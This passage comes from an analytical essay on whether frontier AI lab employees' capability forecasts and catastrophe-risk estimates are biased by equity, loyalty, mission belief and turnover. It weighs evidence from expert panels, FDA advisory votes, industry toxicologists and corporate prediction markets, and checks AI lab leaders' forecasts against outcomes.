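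A second part of the belief can lower the estimates again. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, has said that Anthropic races to get there first because it believes it is the only responsible lab (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). An employee who holds this view might think that the industry as a whole is very dangerous but that their own lab makes it less so. A panel would need to ask about both to learn this, because the employee would seem pessimistic if asked only about the industry and loyal if asked only about the lab.

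Belief in the mission differs from the other influences because employees may have held it before joining the lab, and they would give much the same answer if they worked at a university. A high answer is also not necessarily biased, in the sense of being consistently wrong in one direction. People who joined a lab because they expected rapid progress years ago have been right about a good deal. But a hundred employees who share a belief may have acquired it from the same few books and friends, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgments would be.

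Working at a lab may also change what an employee believes about the risk. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that their industry will kill everyone has to justify to themselves why they work in it. They may decide that others would build the technology anyway, or that they can do more good inside the industry than outside, and keep their 10% estimate. But they may also come to feel that a lower estimate, such as 3%, is more realistic.

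### Departures

Employees who can't reconcile their fears with the job may leave, which lowers the lab's average estimate of the risk even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a lab has 100 employees, of whom 20 put the chance of catastrophe at 40% and 80 put it at 5%. Their mean is 12%. If ten of the more worried employees resign, the mean falls to 8.9%.

The people who leave the labs stay in the field, which makes it harder to compare lab employees with outsiders. Suppose there were originally 90 outside experts with a mean estimate of 10%, two points below the lab employees' mean. If the ten leavers join the outside group, its mean rises to 13%, about four points above the mean of the remaining lab employees, even though none of the 190 people has changed their estimate. A panel that tracked only the two group means might wrongly report that lab employees had become complacent.

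People also leave because they are less worried than their colleagues. A researcher who finds talk of extinction silly may not enjoy working where it comes up regularly, and that departure would raise the lab's average estimate of the risk. Employees who doubt that current methods will lead anywhere also seem more likely to leave than those who think a breakthrough is near, so turnover should raise the average capability forecast too.

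| Influence | Capability forecasts | Risk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Up | Down, unless talk of danger raises the share price |
| Career and loyalty | Up, especially for the employee's own lab | Usually down; up for some safety staff, or where leaders stress danger |
| Belief in the mission | Up | Up for the industry; down for the employee's own lab |
| Departures | Up | Down if the worried leave; up if the sceptics do |

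All four influences should raise capability forecasts, as would inside information about a strong unreleased model, so if lab employees give higher forecasts, we can't tell which of these is responsible. The influences push risk estimates in different directions. If lab employees' average risk estimate is close to that of outside experts, they could be unbiased, or shareholding could have lowered their estimates by about as much as belief in the mission has raised them.

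### Does talk of danger advertise power?

Some critics think equity would raise employees' risk estimates, rather than lower them as is usually predicted. Staff who say that their company's product might end civilisation imply that it is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may care more about the power than the danger. Fear can also lead to regulation that large companies can afford and small rivals can't. On this view, shareholders gain from high risk estimates, so we should trust their high estimates least.

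Companies write prospectuses to sell shares, so if talk of extinction attracted investors, we would expect to find a lot of it in Anthropic's. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, reports only brief mentions of existential risk and a good deal of effort to sound like a normal company. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger considerably.

But companies also have legal reasons to include warnings in a prospectus, because they must disclose important risks and disclosure protects them if shareholders later sue. Reuters had reported in September that Anthropic would warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A warning included on legal advice is weak evidence of what the company's bankers think will sell. The brevity of the discussion is stronger evidence, since Anthropic could have described the danger at length.

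Other technology companies have not behaved as the advertising argument predicts either. Nvidia has probably gained more from the AI boom than any other company, yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By late 2023, when he ran one of the world's best-known companies, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but if fear sold products, he would have had more reason to express it once OpenAI had products to sell.

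The argument that talk of AI risk serves as advertising might apply to some public statements by executives, particularly about dramatic but limited abilities such as hacking. It is much weaker for an anonymous panel, because investors never see the individual answers and a slightly higher published median would advertise every lab's products equally. On such a panel, equity is more likely to lower employees' risk estimates than to raise them.

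### Lying and sincere bias

An employee's interests could distort an answer in two ways. In strategic misreporting, a panelist who believes the risk is 20% writes 5% to influence readers. In sincere bias, the panelist has come to believe 5% and reports it honestly. Both may produce the same published number, but the incentives behind them are very different.

Suppose a panel of 300 publishes only its median probability of a catastrophe, which is 10%. Sixty of the answers are evenly spaced between 5% and 15%, a sixth of a percentage point apart. If an employee who believes 20% answers zero, the answers around the middle each move up one place in the order, and the median falls by a sixth of a point. In a real panel the median often wouldn't move, because people like round numbers and many would answer exactly 10%. An employee whose honest answer is already below the median can't lower it by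 going lower still.

To put a price on this, suppose that every one-point fall in the median raised the value of the employee's company by 0.001%. For Anthropic at the end of its first day of trading, that would be about $13 million. An employee with the average $43.9 million holding would gain

$43,900,000 × 0.00001 × 1/6 ≈ $73.

The price effect is invented, and nobody has shown that a panel's median affects a lab's share price. Even if the effect were a hundred times larger, the gain would be about $7,300, on a holding whose value can change by millions of dollars in a few days. A large shareholder who wanted to raise the share price would have many more effective ways to do it.

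The incentive is stronger if the organisers publish a separate figure for a dozen lab employees, or if colleagues coordinate. If 20 employees agreed to write zero, and their honest answers would have been spread like everyone else's, the median would fall by nearly two points. But they would need to trust each other to keep the agreement secret.

Money may not be the strongest motive for lying. A panelist who thinks billions of lives are at stake might exaggerate the risk in the hope of moving policy slightly, much as people vote in elections they have almost no chance of deciding. The panelist is counting the stakes for everyone, so they remain large even when divided by 300. Outside experts who campaign on AI safety could have the same temptation, and those who campaign against regulation could be tempted to understate the risk.

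Employees can be sincerely biased even if they have no influence over a panel's result. Coming to believe that the risk is small can make them feel better about their job, their shares and their friends at work. That comfort doesn't depend on the panel's size or on whether they join a panel at all.

Paying employees for accuracy is a weak remedy. If the evidence supports a probability of 20% but an employee has talked themselves into 10%, their expected Brier penalty rises by only 0.01. If an organiser paid $1,000 per point of Brier score, the employee would expect to gain only $10 by correcting the mistake, and would first have to suspect they had made one.

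In an experiment reported in *Wishful Thinking* (2011), the economist Guy Mayraz showed people charts of past prices and asked them to predict a future price. He paid them for accuracy, plus a separate sum that rose with the price for some participants and fell with it for others. Those who gained from high prices predicted higher prices than those who gained from low ones. Raising the payment for accuracy didn't reduce this gap, but the gap was smaller when the charts left less room for doubt.

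*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann et al., 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,716 participants had to identify visual patterns. Some patterns meant a possible electric shock or loss of money, and participants were worse at recognising those. Paying participants more for accuracy helped only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer. A near-term benchmark question is somewhat similar to those cases because a forecaster can look up more data, but no amount of effort will make the probability of a catastrophe in 2060 clear.

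An older experiment suggests that people's roles bias how they read evidence more than what they do with it later. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) assigned participants to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit, gave them the case file, and paid them for predicting what a judge had awarded. The two sides' predictions differed by $18,555 on average when participants learned their role before reading the file, and by $6,936 when they learned it afterwards. A lab employee knows their role from the first day and may then read evidence about AI risk for years, so a reminder to be objective at the top of a questionnaire probably won't undo much of the bias.

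These experiments were small and had low stakes, and they can't be used to estimate the size of the bias in lab employees. They do suggest that an organiser should worry more about honest panellists who are wrong in the same direction than about panellists who lie.

### What staff have said against their interest

If money and loyalty were the whole story, lab employees would seldom warn the public about their own industry. In 2026 many did.

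On July 28, employees of several labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) had 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 elsewhere. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

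More than a thousand insiders signed the open letter, but they agreed only that the tools should exist. A signature therefore doesn't show how likely the signatory thought a catastrophe was. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the drafters avoided calling for a slowdown now and left the size of the danger vague so that people with quite different views could sign. The 70 public comments saved by akrolsmir show how much those views differed. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely.

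Signing was also less of a sacrifice than it might appear, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement and an industry-wide slowdown would not put either at a disadvantage to the other. An Anthropic employee who signed was doing what the chief executive had done. But nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid attention online, but others must have thought that a public signature could harm them, even with their employers' approval. Loyalty is a weaker explanation for the comment from Swante Scholz of Google, who signed by name and wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

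Employees who resign give up a salary and usually any stock that hasn't vested, so resigning is a greater sacrifice than signing. Coxon, whose name was on the July list, announced in September that he was leaving Anthropic after three years of research on training AI models there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were locked in a race. Anthropic was about two months from going public, and it is hard to see his decision as a way to make money, so his concern was probably sincere. That doesn't show he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

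Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote that employees' concern increases with seniority. Later that month, in the videos Reuters described, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at at least 10%.

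Hubinger's and Nanda's figures are similar but may not be directly comparable. Hubinger's is more alarming because he gave a deadline, while Nanda's figure, as quoted, has none. Neither is far from what outside researchers have said. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question mentioned losing control of AI. The survey also set no deadline.

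Marks was giving an impression of his colleagues, but if he is right, equity can't be the main influence on senior staff's stated concern, because senior people usually have the most stock. Senior staff at Anthropic are often early staff, who joined a small company with a strong mission long before anyone could sell shares. Belief in the mission may have raised their estimates by more than the stock has lowered them. Researchers would need a survey that recorded both holdings and joining dates to begin to separate the two effects.

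### Why volunteers are not a sample

We can't tell from these statements what the typical lab employee thinks. Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the signatures on the evening of July 28 with staff numbers from LinkedIn. By this rough estimate, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's, and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind. Support at Anthropic could have been anywhere from just under 10%, if everyone who didn't sign disagreed, to nearly 100%, if they agreed but had no chance to sign. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on prominent people, so the difference between companies may partly reflect whom the organisers contacted.

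Coxon, Hubinger and Nanda all signed the July statement, so treating the statement, the resignation and the two risk figures as four separate signs of alarm counts some people twice. Hubinger and Nanda also work on safety, and people who choose that career usually think AI could be harmful.

A panel of volunteers has the same problem, but it is harder to see. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees with the opinions used earlier, so that 200 put the risk at 40% and 800 put it at 5%, for a true mean of 12%. If 30% of the worried employees accept an invitation to a panel because they care about the subject, but only 5% of the others do, the panel has 60 worried members and 40 unworried ones. Their mean is 26%, even though nobody lied or had a biased belief.

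The panel's answers could equally understate employees' concern about AI risk, if fear of reprisal or the need for an employer's approval keeps worried employees from taking part. Without knowing who declined and why, an organiser can't be sure whether the answers overstate or understate that concern.

### Evidence from other fields

Researchers have measured how employers and company ties affect expert judgment in other fields. The closest parallel to capability forecasting comes from prediction markets within companies. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed third firm, where employees traded on matters such as product launches, demand and, at Ford, weekly vehicle sales. The markets' forecasts had a mean squared error up to 25% lower than those of the companies' own experts. The most notable flaw was optimism at Google,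 where traders overpriced outcomes that would be good for the company.

An earlier paper on the Google markets, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2009), found that newly hired employees were more optimistic than others and that the optimism was stronger on days when Google's stock was rising. People who sat within a few feet of each other also tended to trade alike.

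The evidence from Google's internal markets carries over fairly well to questions about what a lab will achieve within a year. Google's employees resemble lab employees, and they were biased towards optimism, as equity and loyalty would predict, but still knew enough to be useful. The link between their optimism and the share price may reflect mood as much as greed, since a trader couldn't raise Google's stock by overpaying in an internal market. But Google's markets had two advantages over a panel. More experienced and successful traders corrected the price by betting against the optimism, whereas a panel's median gives such people no extra weight. Questions also resolved quickly, and the biases generally shrank over time. Nobody gets that kind of practice with catastrophes, and the markets aren't evidence of how employees judge harm.

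Toxicologists are a better comparison for risk. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, surveyed 170 members of the US-based Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public about the dangers of chemicals. Toxicologists in industry generally saw chemicals as less dangerous than those in universities did. Both groups had professional training in the same science, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show whether working in industry changed toxicologists' views or whether those who took industry jobs were already less worried.

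That limits how much of it we can apply to AI labs. The result is what we would expect if equity and loyalty affect risk estimates. But recruitment probably works differently at AI labs. Few people join a chemical company because they fear chemicals will destroy the world, whereas some lab employees joined because of a similar fear about AI. The industry effect on risk estimates could therefore be smaller at a frontier lab than among toxicologists, or even reversed.

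Working in an industry doesn't always make people optimistic about its technology. *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three elicitations from the United States and Europe about the cost of nuclear power in 2030. After allowing for differences in design and expertise, it found that industry experts expected costs 32% higher than academics did, and public-sector experts 14% higher. Experts trying to promote nuclear power would be more likely to give low estimates. The industry experts may have expected higher costs because they had seen more projects run over budget.

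For solar power, however, the same researchers and a colleague found that the type of employer had no effect on central estimates (Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues, 2015). Their paper, *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions on experts' estimates of the future costs of photovoltaics*, combined five studies with 65 experts. A later analysis of 16 elicitations with 169 experts, covering five energy technologies, found that private-sector experts generally gave narrower ranges than academics and public-sector experts (Nemet, Anadón and Verdolini, 2017).

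These are expert elicitations with the same basic design as an AI panel, so they are a closer comparison than a market. They concern cost rather than danger, and the figures don't show which group was more accurate. Still, they are a reason not to adjust every industry panelist's answers by the same amount for optimism. Nuclear engineers may have known about obstacles that academics overlooked. Lab employees sometimes know about obstacles too, but in 2026 they more often knew about progress that outsiders had missed.

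For questions about a particular company, the best evidence comes from the advisers who vote on new drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined the votes of nearly 1,400 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting yes, a member with such ties would have about a 60% chance. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds, which would raise a 50% chance to 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

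Lab employees have an exclusive tie to one company, and a far larger one than most of these FDA advisers had. We should therefore expect at least some bias when a panel asks about an employee's own lab. The comparison is imperfect, though, because FDA advisers vote yes or no in public on a decision worth a great deal to the company, while panelists give anonymous probabilities that may affect nothing. The FDA result is also weak evidence of how employees would answer questions about AI as a whole, which don't concern a single company.

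A biased vote doesn't necessarily change a committee's decision. Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied FDA drug committees from 2001 to 2004 and recalculated the votes without the members who had disclosed conflicts. The margins usually became less favourable to the drug, but the majority didn't change at any meeting. Using the median of a panel's answers similarly limits the effect of bias as long as lab employees are a small minority. It helps much less if they make up a third of the panel and lean in the same direction.

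## Do lab employees on existing panels answer differently, and are they more accurate?

Lab employees have been a very small minority on the AI panels that have published their make-up. Any bias they have can therefore do little to shift a panel's median, but their small numbers also make it hard to find out whether they answer differently from other experts or forecast more accurately.

### Few of them take part

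When Murphy and colleagues recruited for LEAP, 18% of the experts on their initial list worked at top AI labs, but only 8% of those who answered the first survey did, so lab employees were about 40% as likely to take part as the other experts. People with ties to Effective Altruism made up 14% of the list and 28% of the respondents, which made them more than twice as likely to take part as the others. If lab employees with these ties were also more likely to take part than their colleagues, the few employees who answered were not typical of lab staff. LEAP reweights its answers to make up for both imbalances.

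Recruitment from the wider industry list was also low, with 57 of 1,640 people (3.5%) becoming panelists, compared with 10.9% of the policy list. The fee may be part of the reason. LEAP pays experts $2,000 a year for twelve surveys, which the organisers expect to take 30 to 40 minutes each. That is decent money for a postdoc but is unlikely to persuade an engineer with several million dollars in stock, who may also need the employer's permission to take part.

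Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, LEAP classed 76 as industry. Twenty of the 76 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 worked for other large model developers or heavily funded AI companies, or had contributed to a leading model. The remaining 35 mostly came from academic lists and referrals, and LEAP moved them into the industry category because of their current jobs. So the panel had about 20 to 41 lab employees, depending on which companies count as frontier labs. Even on the higher count, nearly half of its industry panelists worked elsewhere.

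Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) had even more trouble recruiting industry participants for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about growth, jobs and inequality. The company employees came from organisations that develop frontier models, so they are closer to a sample of lab employees than LEAP's industry category is. The researchers sent about 2,200 invitations to people in industry, including some duplicates. Thirty people completed the survey, and the researchers kept 27 of the responses. Unless a large share of the invitations were duplicates, fewer than one in fifty of the people invited finished.

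In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 227 of the 272 experts said what kind of organisation they worked for. Nine of them, or 4%, worked at a frontier AI company, while 102 worked at universities. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had fewer raters. Sixty-eight claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, the risk that most directly concerns the labs' own conduct. If lab employees were as common in that group as on the whole panel, about three of the 68 worked at a lab.

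This panel gave the developers of general-purpose AI a high or primary share of the responsibility for nearly all of the 24 risks. That judgment may well be right, but almost none of the people who made it work for those developers.

### What the comparisons found

Most earlier surveys of AI experts sampled people who had published at leading conferences, so they included lab staff as published researchers rather than as a separate group. LEAP was designed to compare computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues used 14 questions on which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Each question covered several dates and percentiles, giving 68 forecasts in total. Comparing each forecast across the six possible pairs of expert categories gave 408 comparisons. The two categories differed significantly at the 5% level in 32 of these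 (7.8%).

If the categories did not differ, we would expect about 20 significant results by chance. Murphy and colleagues regard 32 as similar to that. If the comparisons were independent, we would see 32 or more only about one time in a hundred. But the same people made all 68 forecasts, and someone who expects a high benchmark score in 2027 will usually expect one in 2030 too, so a single chance difference between two groups can show up in several comparisons. The result is compatible with no difference, or with a few real but small ones. Murphy and colleagues think it casts doubt on the popular idea that AI company employees are more optimistic about fast progress.

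Similarly, Karger and colleagues found much more disagreement within their five groups, one of which was AI company employees, than between them. All five groups expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, and the median respondent in each expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, a little above the usual official forecasts of 1.7% to 2.0%.

Lab employees could know far more than economists about AI and still give the same forecast of economic growth, so that agreement is only weak evidence that the two groups know equally much about AI. The experts in this survey disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. An unreleased model's test results reveal little about how fast hospitals and law firms will adopt it, or whether regulators will let them.

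Two older surveys are now mostly of historical interest. In 2021 the researcher Rob Bensinger asked roughly 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, some of them at labs, how likely AI was to do drastic damage to humanity's future. Only 44 replied, a handful from each employer. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, asked 51 people from labs, universities and civil society which safety practices labs should adopt. On average, lab staff agreed with the proposed practices more than the others did, even though the practices would have made extra work for their employers. But endorsing a practice is different from forecasting a harm, and both surveys took place before lab employees gained most of the wealth they now hold in shares.

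### How large a gap could the panels miss?

A comparison with few people on one side can detect only large differences. The standard formula for the smallest gap that a comparison of two averages will reliably detect, in standard deviations, is

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, and adding 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of crossing that threshold when the gap is real. For LEAP's 20 panelists at the five leading companies and its 319 other experts,

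*d* = 2.80 × √(1/20 + 1/319) = 2.80 × 0.23 ≈ 0.65.

LEAP's own tests compare ranks instead of averages, so this is an approximation, but the two methods usually have similar sensitivity.

| Comparison | Group sizes | Smallest gap reliably detected (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP: five leading companies and all other experts | 20 and 319 | 0.65 |
| LEAP: industry and policy panelists | 76 and 119 | 0.41 |
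| Economic survey: AI company employees and a group of unlimited size | 27 and unlimited | 0.54 |
| Delphi study: frontier company staff and other experts | 9 and 218 | 0.95 |

A gap of 0.65 standard deviations is large. In LEAP, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. Murphy and colleagues highlight this as a big disagreement, and it works out to about 0.68 standard deviations. Lab employees would have to differ from other experts by nearly that much for a direct comparison to detect the difference reliably.

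LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems illustrates this in percentage points. The middle half of the experts' answers for 2040 ran from 30% to 81%. If their answers had followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would have been about 37 points, and 0.65 standard deviations would be 24 points. If lab employees really averaged 24 points more than everyone else, the comparison would still miss the difference one time in five. It would miss a 12-point difference about seven times in ten.

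The published comparisons are even less able to detect a difference between lab employees and outside experts, because they use the whole industry category. About a quarter of its members worked at the five leading companies. If the others answered like the rest of the panel, the category average would show about a quarter of any gap between lab employees and outside experts. Lab employees would then have to differ by about 1.6 standard deviations for a comparison of industry with policy panelists to detect the gap reliably.

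Another limit is that none of LEAP's 14 questions is about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. They cover benchmark scores, investment, electricity, drug discovery, AI companions and the general pace and impact of AI.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between subgroups have less statistical power. Their result is decent evidence that the AI industry as a whole doesn't expect a very different future from the one academics and policy researchers expect. It is weak evidence about lab employees in particular, and no evidence about how they judge risk.

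### Lab leaders expect much faster progress

The heads of the labs do seem to differ from the panel by a wide margin. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was five to ten years away, possibly at the lower end of that range.

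LEAP's experts were far more cautious. In the first survey, they gave on average a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. They gave 28% to a "slow" scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant.

By the spring of 2026 the panel had moved only part of the way towards the lab leaders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Under the survey's strict definition, AGI had to outperform a professional in the top 10% of every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times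 the cost of human labour. The lab leaders' statements included no such definition, so different meanings of AGI could explain some of the gap of 15 years or more, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

We can partly check whether the lab employees on the panel agree with their leaders by looking at the industry average. Someone who took Amodei literally might give the rapid scenario roughly an 80% chance. If the 20 panelists at leading companies had done so, and the other 56 industry panelists had given it 23% like everyone else, the industry average would have been 38%. That is about 15 points above the other categories, or about a full standard deviation on this question, and it would probably have stood out. But Murphy and colleagues report only small differences between categories.

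So the lab employees who joined LEAP probably did not, as a group, hold views as extreme as their leaders' public statements. They could easily have forecast moderately faster progress than the rest of the panel, at 33% for instance, without anyone noticing. The employees who joined may also differ from those who declined. Experts took a median of 44 minutes a month, and an engineer who expects AI to transform the world within two years might not want to spend that long on questions about topics such as ride-hailing.

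Murphy and colleagues collected the leaders' forecasts with dates, so we can check some of them.

| Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk, December 2024: AI increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025: Google DeepMind "close to solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, with a result in 12 to 18 months | Nearly right: a rival lab's model solved one after about 20 months |
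| Dario Amodei, 2025, as a LEAP panelist recalled it: AI doing 90% of US coding within six months | Missed, according to the same panelist |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025: AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025: AGI during Trump's second term | Open until January 2029 |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025: AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | Open until May 2030 |
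| Demis Hassabis, August 2025: AGI in five to ten years | Open until 2035 |

Musk's forecast was fairly clearly wrong. In April 2026, nearly four months after his date, the best model METR had tested could complete software tasks with 80% reliability only if they took a human expert about an hour and a half or less. The coding forecast is harder to judge because nobody agreed in advance how to measure the share of code that AI writes.

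Seven statements are too few to establish a track record, and they aren't a fair sample. Murphy and colleagues chose them to illustrate how aggressive the leaders' predictions were, and moderate statements by leaders get less attention. Most of the statements contain no probability, so we can't compute a Brier score. Musk said "increasingly likely", so he could argue that he wasn't wrong. The table suggests that the leaders have been too early about general claims such as surpassing human intelligence, and much closer on the one specific result that a lab was already working towards.

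### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP asked its panel about the Millennium problems between August 18 and September 15, 2025. The median expert gave a probability of 10% for the end of 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. About a year later, OpenAI credited its unreleased model with resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026.

If a confirmed proof is enough to settle the question, the median answer for 2027 earns a Brier penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for an answer of 50%. The middle half of the experts gave answers between 3% and 20% for that date, and the highest tenth of answers started at 44.5%.

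Some panelists gave low answers for 2027 and 2030 partly because of the prize rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, requires at least two years to pass after publication, and these panelists thought this made a positive result by either date almost impossible whatever AI achieved. The rule doesn't explain low answers for 2040, when there would be plenty of time for an award, yet a quarter of the experts still said 30% or less for that year.

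Industry panelists did no better than other experts, as far as the results show. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers the answers of 277 experts, 57 of them industry professionals. All the categories of expert gave similar forecasts for each of the three dates, as did the superforecasters and the public. Forecasts are all scored against the same outcome, so two groups with the same spread of answers get the same average score whatever happens. Industry panelists therefore can't have been much more accurate on this question than other experts, such as economists.

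A few lab employees might have answered differently from the other experts without changing the published median much. Suppose 20 of the 339 experts worked at leading labs, and all 20 had said 95% for 2040 instead of being spread out like everyone else. About ten of them would have moved from below the median to above it. Roughly 170 experts answered between 30% and 81%, so their answers were about 0.3 points apart on average, and the median would have risen from 60% to about 63%.

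Most lab employees had no relevant inside information. OpenAI didn't begin training its model until August 2026, almost a year after the survey closed. The people with inside information in 2025 were those at Google DeepMind who knew about its work on Navier–Stokes. According to a press report that one panelist quoted, a team of 20 had worked on the problem in secret for three years until Hassabis let slip in a January interview that they were close.

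Every panelist could therefore have used a piece of inside information, if they believed it. Many of those with high forecasts cited Hassabis's remark as strong evidence. Most of those with low forecasts didn't mention it or dismissed it. One called it "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests", and another preferred the view of the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the problems. The Clay president turned out to be wrong, though nobody has suggested that the president held shares in an AI lab. Hassabis did have an obvious interest in sounding confident, and his prediction was about two months too early.

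This example shows what a panel can lose by discounting everything an insider says. A panelist who had trusted Hassabis enough to say 70% for 2027 would have had a penalty of 0.09 instead of 0.81. But a panelist who trusted Musk as much would have done badly on a question about 2025, and the two men's incentives would not have shown which one to trust. Hassabis was more reliable because he was talking about a particular project that his own staff were carrying out. Even he was partly lucky, because OpenAI credited its own model, and knowledge of DeepMind's project would not have revealed what a rival would do a year and a half later.

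### Does being closer to the technology help?

No lab has published accuracy scores for its employees' forecasts on these panels. LEAP's organisers plan to compare the accuracy of their groups as more questions resolve. Older tournaments offer a rougher test of whether people who know a technology well predict its progress better than good forecasters who don't.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters. By the autumn of 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

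| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four rows, but still forecast poorly. If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score was about 0.58, compared with 0.82 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, though the experts did so somewhat less.

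That could mean that they understood the technology better, or that people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it and, in the case of AI, happened to be right. The tournament's climate questions make the second explanation more plausible. On two of them, experts were more optimistic about their own field than superforecasters were, and less accurate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

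The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 near-term questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual forecast by about one standard deviation, more than five times that difference.

These domain experts were not necessarily lab employees, and the published scores don't separate people by employer. The forecasts also date from 2022, before ChatGPT, when the gap between what labs had and what the public could see was probably smaller than it is now. The result gives us some reason to expect lab employees to forecast AI capabilities better than outsiders, but less reason to credit inside information, since people who are merely enthusiastic about a technology will also look accurate whenever it advances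 quickly.

Outsiders' forecasts are sometimes accurate enough to leave little room for improvement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median survey forecasts with year-end results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, forecasters expected a top score of 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests open-ended machine learning research, they expected 1.1, and the result was 1.13. They overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and underestimated progress on computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and professional hacking challenges (62% forecast, 82% actual).

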